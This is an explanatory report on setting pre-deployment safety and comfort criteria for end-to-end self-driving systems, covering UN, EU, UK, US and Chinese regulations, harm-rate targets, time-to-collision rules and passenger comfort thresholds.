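# Safety and comfort requirements for end-to-end driving systems before deployment

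## End-to-end driving policies and modular stacks

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path or into steering, braking and acceleration commands. The alternative is a modular stack, which splits the driving software into parts, usually perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers specify each part's inputs and required outputs, and can build and test the parts one at a time.

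The idea of driving with a single network dates to 1989, when ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units, steered a vehicle using a small camera image and a laser range finder (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). For most of the time since, serious driving systems used modular stacks. Tesla rebuilt its driver-assistance software around one network in 2024, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) treats that release as the turning point for the wider industry.

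"End-to-end" once described systems that mapped camera pixels directly to a steering angle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any system whose training couples its parts through the final driving objective, even if the system keeps detected objects, maps or other structure inside. This broader usage is now common, so an assessor cannot tell from the label alone whether there is anything inside the network to inspect.

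### One pedestrian, two kinds of software

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a delivery van at the kerb, 20 metres ahead. At that speed, the car will cover the distance in 1.8 seconds.

In a modular stack of the kind Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the sensors supply camera images, radar returns and laser range points, and a localisation step places the car on a detailed map. Perception turns this data into a list of objects. If there is a stationary van and a pedestrian walking towards the lane, the list contains a box for each, with the pedestrian's position and velocity. Prediction uses the list to generate possible paths for the next few seconds, in which she either keeps walking or notices the car and stops. Planning picks a trajectory, a series of positions with times attached, that stops the car short of her. Control turns the trajectory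 into brake and steering commands. An engineer can read the data passed between stages and check, for instance, when the pedestrian first appeared on the list.

The list leaves out context, however. Kapse points out that a detector typically outputs only a box and a class label. That format has no field for a pair of feet seen under the van half a second earlier. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just as lessons end. Perception correctly marks the road ahead as free space, as it would an open motorway lane. The free-space map doesn't show that the car should slow down on the school street because children may come out between parked vehicles.

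In an end-to-end policy, the first layers of the network convert camera images into arrays of numbers called features, and later layers convert the features into a trajectory. No stage has to output a pedestrian detection before the next can act, so a pedestrian's feet visible under a van can lower the planned speed without passing a detection threshold, provided that training has made the network sensitive to them. If the car fails to brake, engineers may have no list of detected objects to examine.

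### Three network designs

How much an engineer can read out of the network depends on its design. The simplest design outputs controls directly. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a nine-layer network to map the image from one front camera to the inverse of the turning radius. After training on about 72 hours of recorded driving, the network steered a car roughly 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns. It had no brake output, so it could not have braked in the van scene. The researchers intended the early layers to extract features and the last ones to act as the controller, but noted that the two roles cannot be clearly separated when the layers are trained jointly.

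*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, the standard example of a jointly trained network with intermediate outputs. UniAD converts images from cameras around the car into a grid of features seen from above. Four modules then track road users, map the lanes, forecast everyone's motion and predict which patches of ground will be occupied, and a planner uses their results. The modules exchange queries, which are vectors of learned numbers, one for each road user or map element. The tracker creates a pedestrian's query when it first detects her and uses it to follow her from frame to frame. The motion module decodes the query into possible paths, and the occupancy module uses it to mark the ground she may cover. An engineer can display all of these outputs, but the query also carries information that the display doesn't show.

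Hu and colleagues tested whether these extra tasks improve planning. On recorded city drives, a version with no intermediate tasks planned paths that hit something 0.773% of the time on average, compared with 0.430% for the full network. A network with the same tasks on separate output branches did worse than either, at 0.941%, so the benefit came from feeding the intermediate results into the planner. These rates are reasonable evidence for the design, but they are a poor guide to collisions on a real street because nothing in a recorded drive reacts to the plan.

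The intermediate outputs have limited value as proof. Hu and colleagues also found cases in which the tracker missed an object but the plan stayed sensible, which shows that the planner does not work solely from the displayed objects. A correct display could presumably accompany a bad plan too.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also uses text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) starts from a language model that accepts images and trains it to write a short account of the driving decision and its causes before it produces a path. In the van scene, the text would select "yield" from a fixed list of decisions and give the pedestrian as the reason. A second network, the action expert, then generates the motion. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this network uses the language model's internal state as well as its words, and refines random noise in several steps into values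 for acceleration and curvature. A motion formula converts these values into a trajectory about six seconds long. NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds for the whole process on a vehicle, during which the car in the example moves about a metre.

If a driving model produces a sensible sentence about a pedestrian and the car brakes, the sentence is weak evidence that the car braked because of her. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on questions about cause and effect in real driving scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. The study also asked the models for trajectories under changed conditions, such as a light that had been red instead of green, and found no correlation across models between answering well and planning well. This result compares models with one another and relies on synthesised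 reference trajectories, so it does not prove that the text and the path are unconnected inside any one model. NVIDIA rewarded agreement between the two during training and reports a 37% improvement in it.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded driving. The network receives sensor data and proposes an action, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between that action and what the human did. Bojarski and colleagues measured this gap as the squared difference between the two steering values, averaged over many frames. Because the recordings show mostly good driving, a policy that drifts half a metre towards the kerb receives views that hardly occur in its training data, makes a larger error, and drifts further. To address this, the team shifted and rotated recorded images and labelled each with the steering that would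 bring the car back on course within two seconds. Rare events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, are harder to fix this way because they make up so little of all driving that they barely affect the average error.

Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy, usually in simulation, to maximise its expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$. The reward function adds points for progress or smoothness and deducts them for collisions. Training can present the same pedestrian thousands of times, appearing earlier, later or running. It also exposes the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes, which imitation learning never does. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step recipe that uses imitation for ordinary competence, then reinforcement learning for rare and dangerous cases. They identify reward design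 and simulator realism as the weak points. People who set requirements can use the reward to build numerical safety and comfort limits into training. If the acceptance test uses the same formula as the reward, a high score is weaker evidence that the policy is safe and comfortable, because the policy was trained to maximise that score.

### What joint training gains and costs

The main argument for end-to-end training, as the school street example illustrates, is that every interface between modules discards information, and the engineers who designed the interface had to guess in advance what would matter. Training modules separately can also give them mismatched aims. Guan and colleagues observe that perception modules may improve on detection measures that are only weakly related to planning. For example, missing a pedestrian far behind the car can lower a detector's score as much as missing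 one in front of it. In *UniTeD* (2026), replacing separate perception and planning with a unified network, while keeping the same type of planner, produced a real but modest gain of 2.8 points on PDMS, a composite score out of 100 for planned trajectories.

Hand-written rules also have limits. In a talk quoted by Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said that the company used a modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but gave it up because "codifying human values was really difficult". He seems to have in mind judgements that most drivers make every day but few people could write down, such as how far to swing out around the van when a cyclist is coming the other way.

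However, an end-to-end policy is harder to test than a modular stack. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces let engineers assure each part of a modular stack on its own, and replace one part without re-examining the whole system, so long as every part meets its specification. An end-to-end policy has no separately specified pedestrian detector with a required detection rate. Retraining it to handle the van scene better can change how it merges onto a motorway. When something goes wrong, the cause is also harder to find. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Nissan plans to sell cars with software from the British company Wayve. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls that system the most advanced but "difficult to peer into".

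However, the modular advantage is smaller than it sounds. Perception in a modern modular stack is itself a set of neural networks, and nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Ullrich and colleagues add that assuring prediction and planning separately reaches its limits as the two come to depend on each other. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told the same reporter that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other", and the published comparisons don't contradict him, since they show only that joint training improves planning scores on benchmarks. The main drawback of joint training is that the resulting system is harder to prove safe.

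### Where the car drives, and who is watching

How much developers have to prove before deployment depends on two things outside the network. One is the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is a central concern if the ODD includes residential streets at dusk, but a remote one if it is restricted to motorways. Developers can therefore reduce what they have to prove by narrowing the ODD. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this in Austin, where it began inside a geofenced area and widened it as operating data came in. But nothing in a trained network marks the ODD's boundary. The network will output a trajectory in heavy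 snow whether or not its training data contained any, so if snow is outside the ODD, something else has to keep the car from driving in it.

Systems also differ in whether a human supervises them. In a supervised system, Level 2 in J3016, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within its ODD with no one supervising; SAE International applies the term to Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3 a person must still take over on request, but need not watch the road until then. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission in support of European approval, rightly stresses that the levels record the design intention and the division of responsibility, and that a very capable system remains Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise. The same network could therefore be used in either kind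 of system.

The developer of a supervised system must show that the human and the software are safe together. Tesla argues that its system should not be judged on manoeuvres alone, because driver monitoring, warnings and education are part of the safety design. Without a supervisor, failing to detect a pedestrian whom an attentive driver would have noticed would lead to a collision. The developer must also show that the car can bring itself to a safe stop when it cannot continue. A low collision rate in supervised driving therefore does not show that the same software would be as safe driving alone, because that rate leaves out the collisions that drivers prevented.

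### What the companies call end-to-end

Tesla and Wayve both use the term "end-to-end" for their own systems in 2026. Tesla describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving, but states on its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the feature does not make the car autonomous. Wayve calls its technology end-to-end AI in a February 2026 release reposted by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Its president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that a single network turns sensor inputs into driving actions. Wayve's first rides with Uber in London nevertheless began with a licensed driver supervising, as IoT Insider reported in September.

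Waymo uses end-to-end training but rejects a purely end-to-end system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose training signal runs through all its parts, but which also outputs objects and road layout that other software can check, much as UniAD does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticises both the "modular spaghetti" of many small models and the black box of a single one, and treats a separate validation layer in the car as essential. Companies describing their own products have an interest in making rivals' approaches sound reckless or obsolete, and the designs are more alike than these descriptions suggest. According to Claims Journal, Wayve's engine also produces a safety map of the traffic around it, and UniAD ends with a hand-written optimisation step that pushes the planned path away from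 occupied ground. Many products combine learned and hand-written parts, so an assessor has to find out which code can still change the path after the network has proposed it.

Before testing whether an end-to-end driving policy is fit to carry passengers, engineers state an acceptable level of risk and set limits on how hard the car may brake, swerve or jolt the people inside. They then score the policy's planned trajectories on recorded drives, run it in simulations that respond to its actions, and test it on tracks and public roads. They trace failures to their causes and assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Independent checks must also protect the car while it drives. The company then decides whether to release the policy, and must revisit that decision in some form each time it retrains the network.

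## Setting the safety criteria

An acceptance criterion is a stated level of risk or performance that a driving system must meet before release. "Safer than a human" is too vague to be one, because a test engineer would still need to know which human, driving where, and which kinds of harm count. International rules agreed in June 2026 settle some of these questions but leave the manufacturer to set the numbers.

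### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They share a technical foundation and apply to Level 3 and above, so they do not cover supervised systems.

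Both texts require an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk. Regulation 185 also requires, as a general concept, that the ADS be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a requirement the UK government quotes in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on safety principles. The manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case and run a safety management system, meaning audited company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the ADS's life.

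The rules on driving behaviour in the January draft of GTR 26 are qualitative, and the draft contains no maximum crash rate or other numerical performance threshold. The law firm Sidley quotes several of the rules in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. At WP.29's March session, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has to propose its own threshold, justify it, and defend its evidence that the system meets it.

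The two texts differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply such a regulation are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals. GTR 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may choose to turn into law.

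Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of those countries object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. In June, UN News reported the wait as roughly one month, which cannot be right for this regulation.

### The competent and careful driver

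The comparison with a human driver depends heavily on how an assessor models the human. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and the driver brakes at 6 m/s². With a reaction time of one second, the car hits her at about 15 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it hits her at about 33 km/h. If the driver had already slowed to 30 km/h because the van hid part of the kerb, the car would stop short of her in both cases. An assessor who models the competent and careful driver only as a reaction time and a braking rate will miss the effect of slowing down early, which matters most here.

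WP.29 is preparing a guidance document that may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A draft amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the comparator, taking national differences into account. They could compare the system with a reference driver, check it against a set of behaviours, or do both, and the draft does not rank these approaches. Manufacturers who use data on a population of drivers would have to select and interpret it appropriately. The advice is sensible, but two manufacturers could follow it and arrive at very different criteria.

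Some authorities are using human driving tests to define the behaviours more concretely. According to *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW is considering an assessment for automated lane keeping that defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two British agencies have adapted the assessment framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles.

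The UK government believes that if vehicles show careful and competent behaviours, the fleet as a whole will reach that standard of safety. This inference is the weak step in a purely behavioural approach. A driving examiner who watches someone handle 20 junctions can assume that the candidate also recognises a pedestrian in an unusual coat. The examiner cannot assume this of a neural network, which could drive very well on the test route but fail on rare inputs that the test did not include. The safety criteria therefore need to include a rate of harm as well as a behavioural test.

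### What the EU, UK, US and China require

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Manually driven vehicles include those with drunk or tired drivers, so on a literal reading this is a lower standard than the UN's competent and careful driver.

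Point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria that take account of accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A single car driving day and night would take more than 1,100 years to accumulate that much time. The figure is not a legal limit, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result involves no unreasonable risk.

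*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March 2026, kept the definition and the footnote unchanged. It revised other definitions and added requirements for valet parking, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h. A parking system must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that are in its path, cross it or cut in. This absolute rule is more realistic in a car park than on a main road, because a slow car can stop in a few metres.

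In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, and something safer overall than the average driver. The government's draft of June 2026 proposes equivalence to careful and competent drivers. One reason it gives in *Automated vehicles* is that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and another is that rules stricter than the UN's would delay deployment. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

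The United States had no federal safety rule for ADS in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, wrote in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a process for incorporating a new GTR, in part or in full. A country that concludes it cannot do so explains why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but that the text may still influence what American regulators accept as credible evidence.

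China has gone further towards binding rules. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 applies to Level 3 and Level 4 passenger and goods vehicles from 1 July 2027. The agency had reported in June 2026 that new vehicles that fail the standard will not receive type approval and cannot go on sale. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice on the March version of the standard, lists both an assessment of the safety case and conformity tests among the methods. China's representative told a UN working party in January that the national rule builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions. A developer who plans to sell in both Europe and China will therefore probably need more than one set of criteria.

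### Rates of harm

An overall rate, such as deaths per hour, is the most direct measure of safety available, but it can hide a transfer of risk from one group of road users to another. A robotaxi fleet could greatly reduce deaths among car occupants, increase deaths among cyclists, and still cause fewer deaths per hour than human drivers. The EU definition of unreasonable risk would not prevent this by itself, because it counts occupants and other road users together. Under a separate EU rule, protecting people outside the vehicle must not be subordinated to protecting those inside. Developers can help put that principle into practice by setting a separate limit for each type of road user.

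Safety criteria also need separate limits for different severities of crash. Deaths are so rare that a small fleet may record none for years even if it is unsafe, while minor collisions accumulate quickly. But minor collisions are a poor guide to the risk of severe ones, because a driving policy that often scrapes bollards may be excellent at avoiding fatal crashes, or the reverse.

*Automated vehicles* cites research published by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than a human benchmark, along with 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists, so the improvement extended beyond passengers. The UK government interprets these figures as evidence that the fleet performs better than an average driver, but they do not show how it would compare with a careful and competent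 one.

### From a human death rate to a target

Suppose a developer plans a robotaxi service on city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, but not in snow. The developer could start from the EU's indicative rate, but would have to adjust it for these streets and for a careful driver, because the Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars across the EU. The percentages in this example are invented to show the method; in practice, the developer would take them from local crash records and traffic surveys.

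| Step | Assumption | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the EU's indicative rate | All roads and the four vehicle types | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Adjust to the ODD | The human rate on these streets is 60% of the general rate | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Adjust to careful drivers | Impaired, distracted or speeding drivers account for 40% of deaths and 10% of driving hours | $4.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
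| Set a limit for pedestrians | Pedestrians make up half of those killed | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The adjustment to careful drivers is easy to get wrong because the careless drivers' hours have to be removed as well as their deaths. Removing their 40% of deaths leaves $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$, which the developer then divides by 0.9 to account for their hours. The adjustment to the ODD has a larger effect on safety. A developer who skipped it and kept $10^{-7}$ would accept a death rate two-thirds higher than that of human drivers on the same streets, which the EU would count as an unreasonable risk.

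At an average speed of 25 km/h, the target of $4.0 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour equals 1.6 deaths per billion kilometres. The criterion should state that only driving time counts, because an hourly target becomes easier to meet if the developer includes time spent parked and waiting for a passenger. If the same hourly target were applied to a motorway service averaging 100 km/h, it would allow only 0.4 deaths per billion kilometres, a quarter as many as at 25 km/h.

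If 500 of these cars each drove 12 hours a day, they would drive about 2.2 million hours a year. At exactly the target rate, the fleet would cause an average of one death about every 11 years. The developer cannot wait for deaths to find out whether the policy meets the target, and proving such a rate before release would require driving an enormous distance. If careful human drivers on these streets caused 20 serious injuries for every death, the matching limit for the fleet would be fewer than two serious injuries a year, which the developer could start to check after launch.

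### Rules of behaviour

Rules about individual manoeuvres take only a few hours to test. Many of them use time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or path. For a car approaching a slower vehicle in the same lane, TTC is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car 30 metres behind a vehicle that is 5 m/s slower has a TTC of six seconds.

The EU regulation uses TTC to decide which sudden cut-ins an ADS must be able to handle. The system has to avoid a collision if, at the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, the TTC is above

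$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the maximum deceleration, $\rho$ is the delay before braking starts, and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. When the ADS is 30 km/h faster than the vehicle cutting in, the threshold is 0.94 seconds, or a gap of just under eight metres. If the other driver cuts in ten metres ahead, the ADS must avoid a crash, provided the vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At six metres the rule no longer presumes that it can. For a bus with standing passengers, which cannot brake as hard without throwing them over, the threshold rises to 1.9 seconds.

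A car driving two metres behind a lorry at the same speed is unsafe, but its TTC is infinite because the gap is not closing. The criteria therefore need a distance rule as well. The EU regulation requires appropriate distances from other road users and adds a test of whether they are sufficient: the ADS must not hit the vehicle in front even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless a third vehicle has cut in between them.

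Right of way has its own thresholds. When an ADS turns across a road, traffic with priority should not have to slow down. In dense traffic the regulation allows some slowing, with a minimum TTC based on the other driver taking 1.5 seconds to react and braking at no more than 3 m/s². On those assumptions, a driver approaching at 50 km/h would need about 53 metres to stop. An ADS that pulls out 30 metres ahead would rely on that driver to brake much harder, even if no one is injured.

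At speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation requires the ADS to avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, as the van does, the ADS need only slow the car by 20 km/h before impact. In the van scene, a policy that hit the pedestrian at 20 km/h would pass this test, even though the regulation's own braking figures imply that the car could stop in about 13 metres. The manufacturer could not rely on that pass alone, because the general rules also require the system to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to anticipate hidden pedestrians. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed the requirement for anticipation but objected that the test parameters did not explicitly include it. The objection is a good one, because anticipation is what distinguishes a careful driver from a fast one.

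Developers also need to decide how to count collisions that someone else caused. Counting all collisions penalises a policy for being hit from behind at a red light, but counting only at-fault collisions would excuse a policy that often brakes for no reason, because the law usually blames the driver behind. Setting limits on both is safer. A limit on unreasonable disruption of traffic, which the UN rules also include, keeps a developer from meeting every other criterion with a car that hardly moves. The UK has proposed guidance to keep this rule from penalising ordinary interactions, such as joining a road from a slip road or waiting to turn, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

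### The dispute over qualitative criteria

An industry group and a consumer group both told NHTSA that comparison with a human driver is not enough by itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, complained that the comparison "lacks objective measurement criteria" and asked for performance metrics based on specific scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, called the comparison foundational as a general concept but insufficient without objective criteria for judging compliance.

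The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about who should do the checking. The Alliance wants to keep the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and argues that third-party review does not remove the subjectivity from a safety case. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, because otherwise only the company selling a system would decide whether it is safe enough. It also cites its December 2024 survey, in which 68% of American adults thought that safety standards for automated vehicles should be stricter than those for ordinary cars. Consumer Reports has the stronger argument, because the outcome depends more on who applies a criterion when the criterion is vague, and a manufacturer has an interest in reading it generously.

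The Alliance also objects to the rule that the ADS shall not cause collisions, which it considers unachievable given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. The word "cause" partly answers this objection, since a car that cannot stop for someone who jumps in front of it has arguably not caused the crash. But the line between causing a collision and merely being involved in one is unclear. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping was more carefully worded, and its text, as reproduced by Lexploria, prohibits only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Alliance would prefer to reframe the rule around unreasonable risk. That would make it achievable, but the developer would still have to decide how much risk is reasonable.

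Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) discuss metrics and checklists as a way to make regulation concrete, and note that lawmakers have to balance legal certainty against the risk of overregulation. Fixed tests have a particular weakness when applied to end-to-end policies. A developer can add thousands of simulated cut-ins to the training data at exactly the published speeds and distances, and the policy may improve far more on those than on the cut-ins that happen in traffic. Published thresholds are still useful as a minimum if the assessor can vary the scenarios and keep some of them secret.

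Despite its criticisms, the Alliance supported adopting the GTR. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Regulators seem to agree, because GlobalAutoRegs reports that they plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### What the rules assume about the software

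Siddartha Khastgir calls the UN approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). That is accurate for most of the criteria above, because crash rates and TTC describe the car's movements, which engineers can measure from outside the car. On a test track, engineers already know where the dummy pedestrian is, so they don't need a list of detected objects from the network.

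The EU's documentation requirements suit a modular stack better than an end-to-end network. The manufacturer must describe the system's main functions and functional architecture, outline its software in a block diagram or similar, and report basic performance in areas such as object detection and planning. The developer of a network like UniAD can at least point to its tracking and motion modules, but a network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking would appear as a single box. However, these requirements only concern describing the system, and the regulation sets no separate detection rate that a perception module must reach. The March 2026 amendments also define a "tactical function" as one capability that includes perceiving the surroundings, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out, which suits an end-to-end policy reasonably well.

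Other requirements are worded neutrally but are harder for an end-to-end developer to meet. An ADS must recognise the conditions of its ODD, including rain, fog, light levels and road type, so the developer has to train the network to report them or install a separate monitor.

The EU also forbids an ADS to weigh human lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid putting someone at risk. In a modular stack with a hand-written planner, an assessor can read the planner's cost function and confirm that it contains no term for age or sex. An end-to-end policy may have learned such a preference from its training data without anyone intending it. The developer would have to test for it by running the same scene many times with different pedestrians and comparing the paths the policy chooses.

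The UN rules bar an ADS from relying on self-modifying software that learns in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. An end-to-end policy can comply if its weights stay fixed while the car is on the road and change only when the developer releases a new version.

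## Setting the comfort limits

A car can meet all of its safety criteria and still make its passengers ill. Comfort limits cover how the car moves in normal driving, including how hard it brakes for a red light, how fast it takes a bend, and how often it speeds up and slows down in traffic. The law sets few of these limits, so developers must choose most of them. The thresholds researchers use most widely come from recordings of human drivers, but limits based on passengers' own ratings are considerably stricter.

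### Measuring the motion

Passengers barely notice a steady speed, but they feel changes in speed and direction. Longitudinal acceleration, along the length of the car, presses them into the seat when the car speeds up and against the belt when it brakes. Lateral acceleration pushes them sideways in a bend. It equals

$$a_{lat} = v\,\omega = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $r$ is the radius of the bend, and $\omega$ is the yaw rate, the speed at which the car rotates about its vertical axis. A car that takes a bend of 20 metres' radius at 30 km/h has a yaw rate of 0.42 radians per second and a lateral acceleration of 3.5 m/s². At 20 km/h the lateral acceleration is only 1.5 m/s², because it depends on the square of the speed.

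Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Engineers usually calculate it from successive measurements:

$$j = \frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{a_k - a_{k-1}}{\Delta t}$$

where $a_k$ is the acceleration at the $k$-th measurement and $\Delta t$ is the time between measurements. Criticality Metrics' *Longitudinal Jerk (LongJ)* describes jerk as a measure of how abrupt a manoeuvre is, and notes its use on trains and buses, where it bears on whether standing passengers can react in time. Someone holding a rail can lean against steady braking, but may fall if the same braking arrives within a tenth of a second.

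A jerk limit means little unless it specifies how to process the acceleration signal. Calculating jerk amplifies sensor noise, so engineers smooth the acceleration first. If a car's deceleration rises from zero to 2 m/s² in a quarter of a second, the jerk is 8 m/s³, but an engineer who averages over one second will report 2 m/s³. The same stop could pass or fail a limit of 5 m/s³ depending on the filter.

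For vibration, the usual measure comes from the international standard ISO 2631. It filters the acceleration to give more weight to the frequencies at which the body is most sensitive, then takes the root mean square:

$$a_w = \left[\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T a_w(t)^2\,dt\right]^{1/2}$$

where $a_w(t)$ is the filtered acceleration at time $t$ and $T$ is the length of the measurement. This works well for a constant rumble from the road but can hide a single bad event. Five seconds of braking at 3 m/s² in an otherwise perfectly smooth 20-minute ride would give an average of only 0.19 m/s², even before filtering.

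### What passengers find uncomfortable

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how people rate single manoeuvres. The participants, 23 university staff and students, sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform, which pushed them forwards, backwards, left or right. The researchers chose peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³, although the platform could not travel far enough to produce the gentlest jerks. Each participant gave a number to the discomfort of 136 pushes, and afterwards matched those numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible".

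Peak acceleration was the best predictor of discomfort. For a smooth forward push, the typical participant's rating was "excellent" up to 0.28 m/s², no worse than "so-so" up to 1.23 m/s², and "terrible" above 2.12 m/s². These thresholds were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pushes, which correspond to braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways ones. Participants tolerated another 0.26 m/s² when acceleration rose and fell at a constant rate instead of following a sine curve.

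Contrary to what the researchers expected, pushes with higher jerk were on average slightly less uncomfortable at a given peak acceleration, probably because they were over sooner. Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 participants but increased it for six, and some said afterwards that a stronger kick felt worse. The experiment also left out the near-instant changes in acceleration that occur in abrupt braking. It therefore gives good support for limiting acceleration, but much weaker support for any particular jerk limit for seated passengers.

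The ISO vibration measure explained only 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, while a model of how the inner ear and brain perceive acceleration explained 64%. To predict whether passengers will dislike a particular stop, developers should therefore look at its peak acceleration before its weighted average.

These thresholds are probably too strict for an ordinary ride. The participants could not see what was coming, and several said that the unpredictability was unpleasant. Human drivers also sometimes exceed the "terrible" level. In the team's recordings of city driving in The Hague, the 99th percentile of acceleration was 2.2 m/s².

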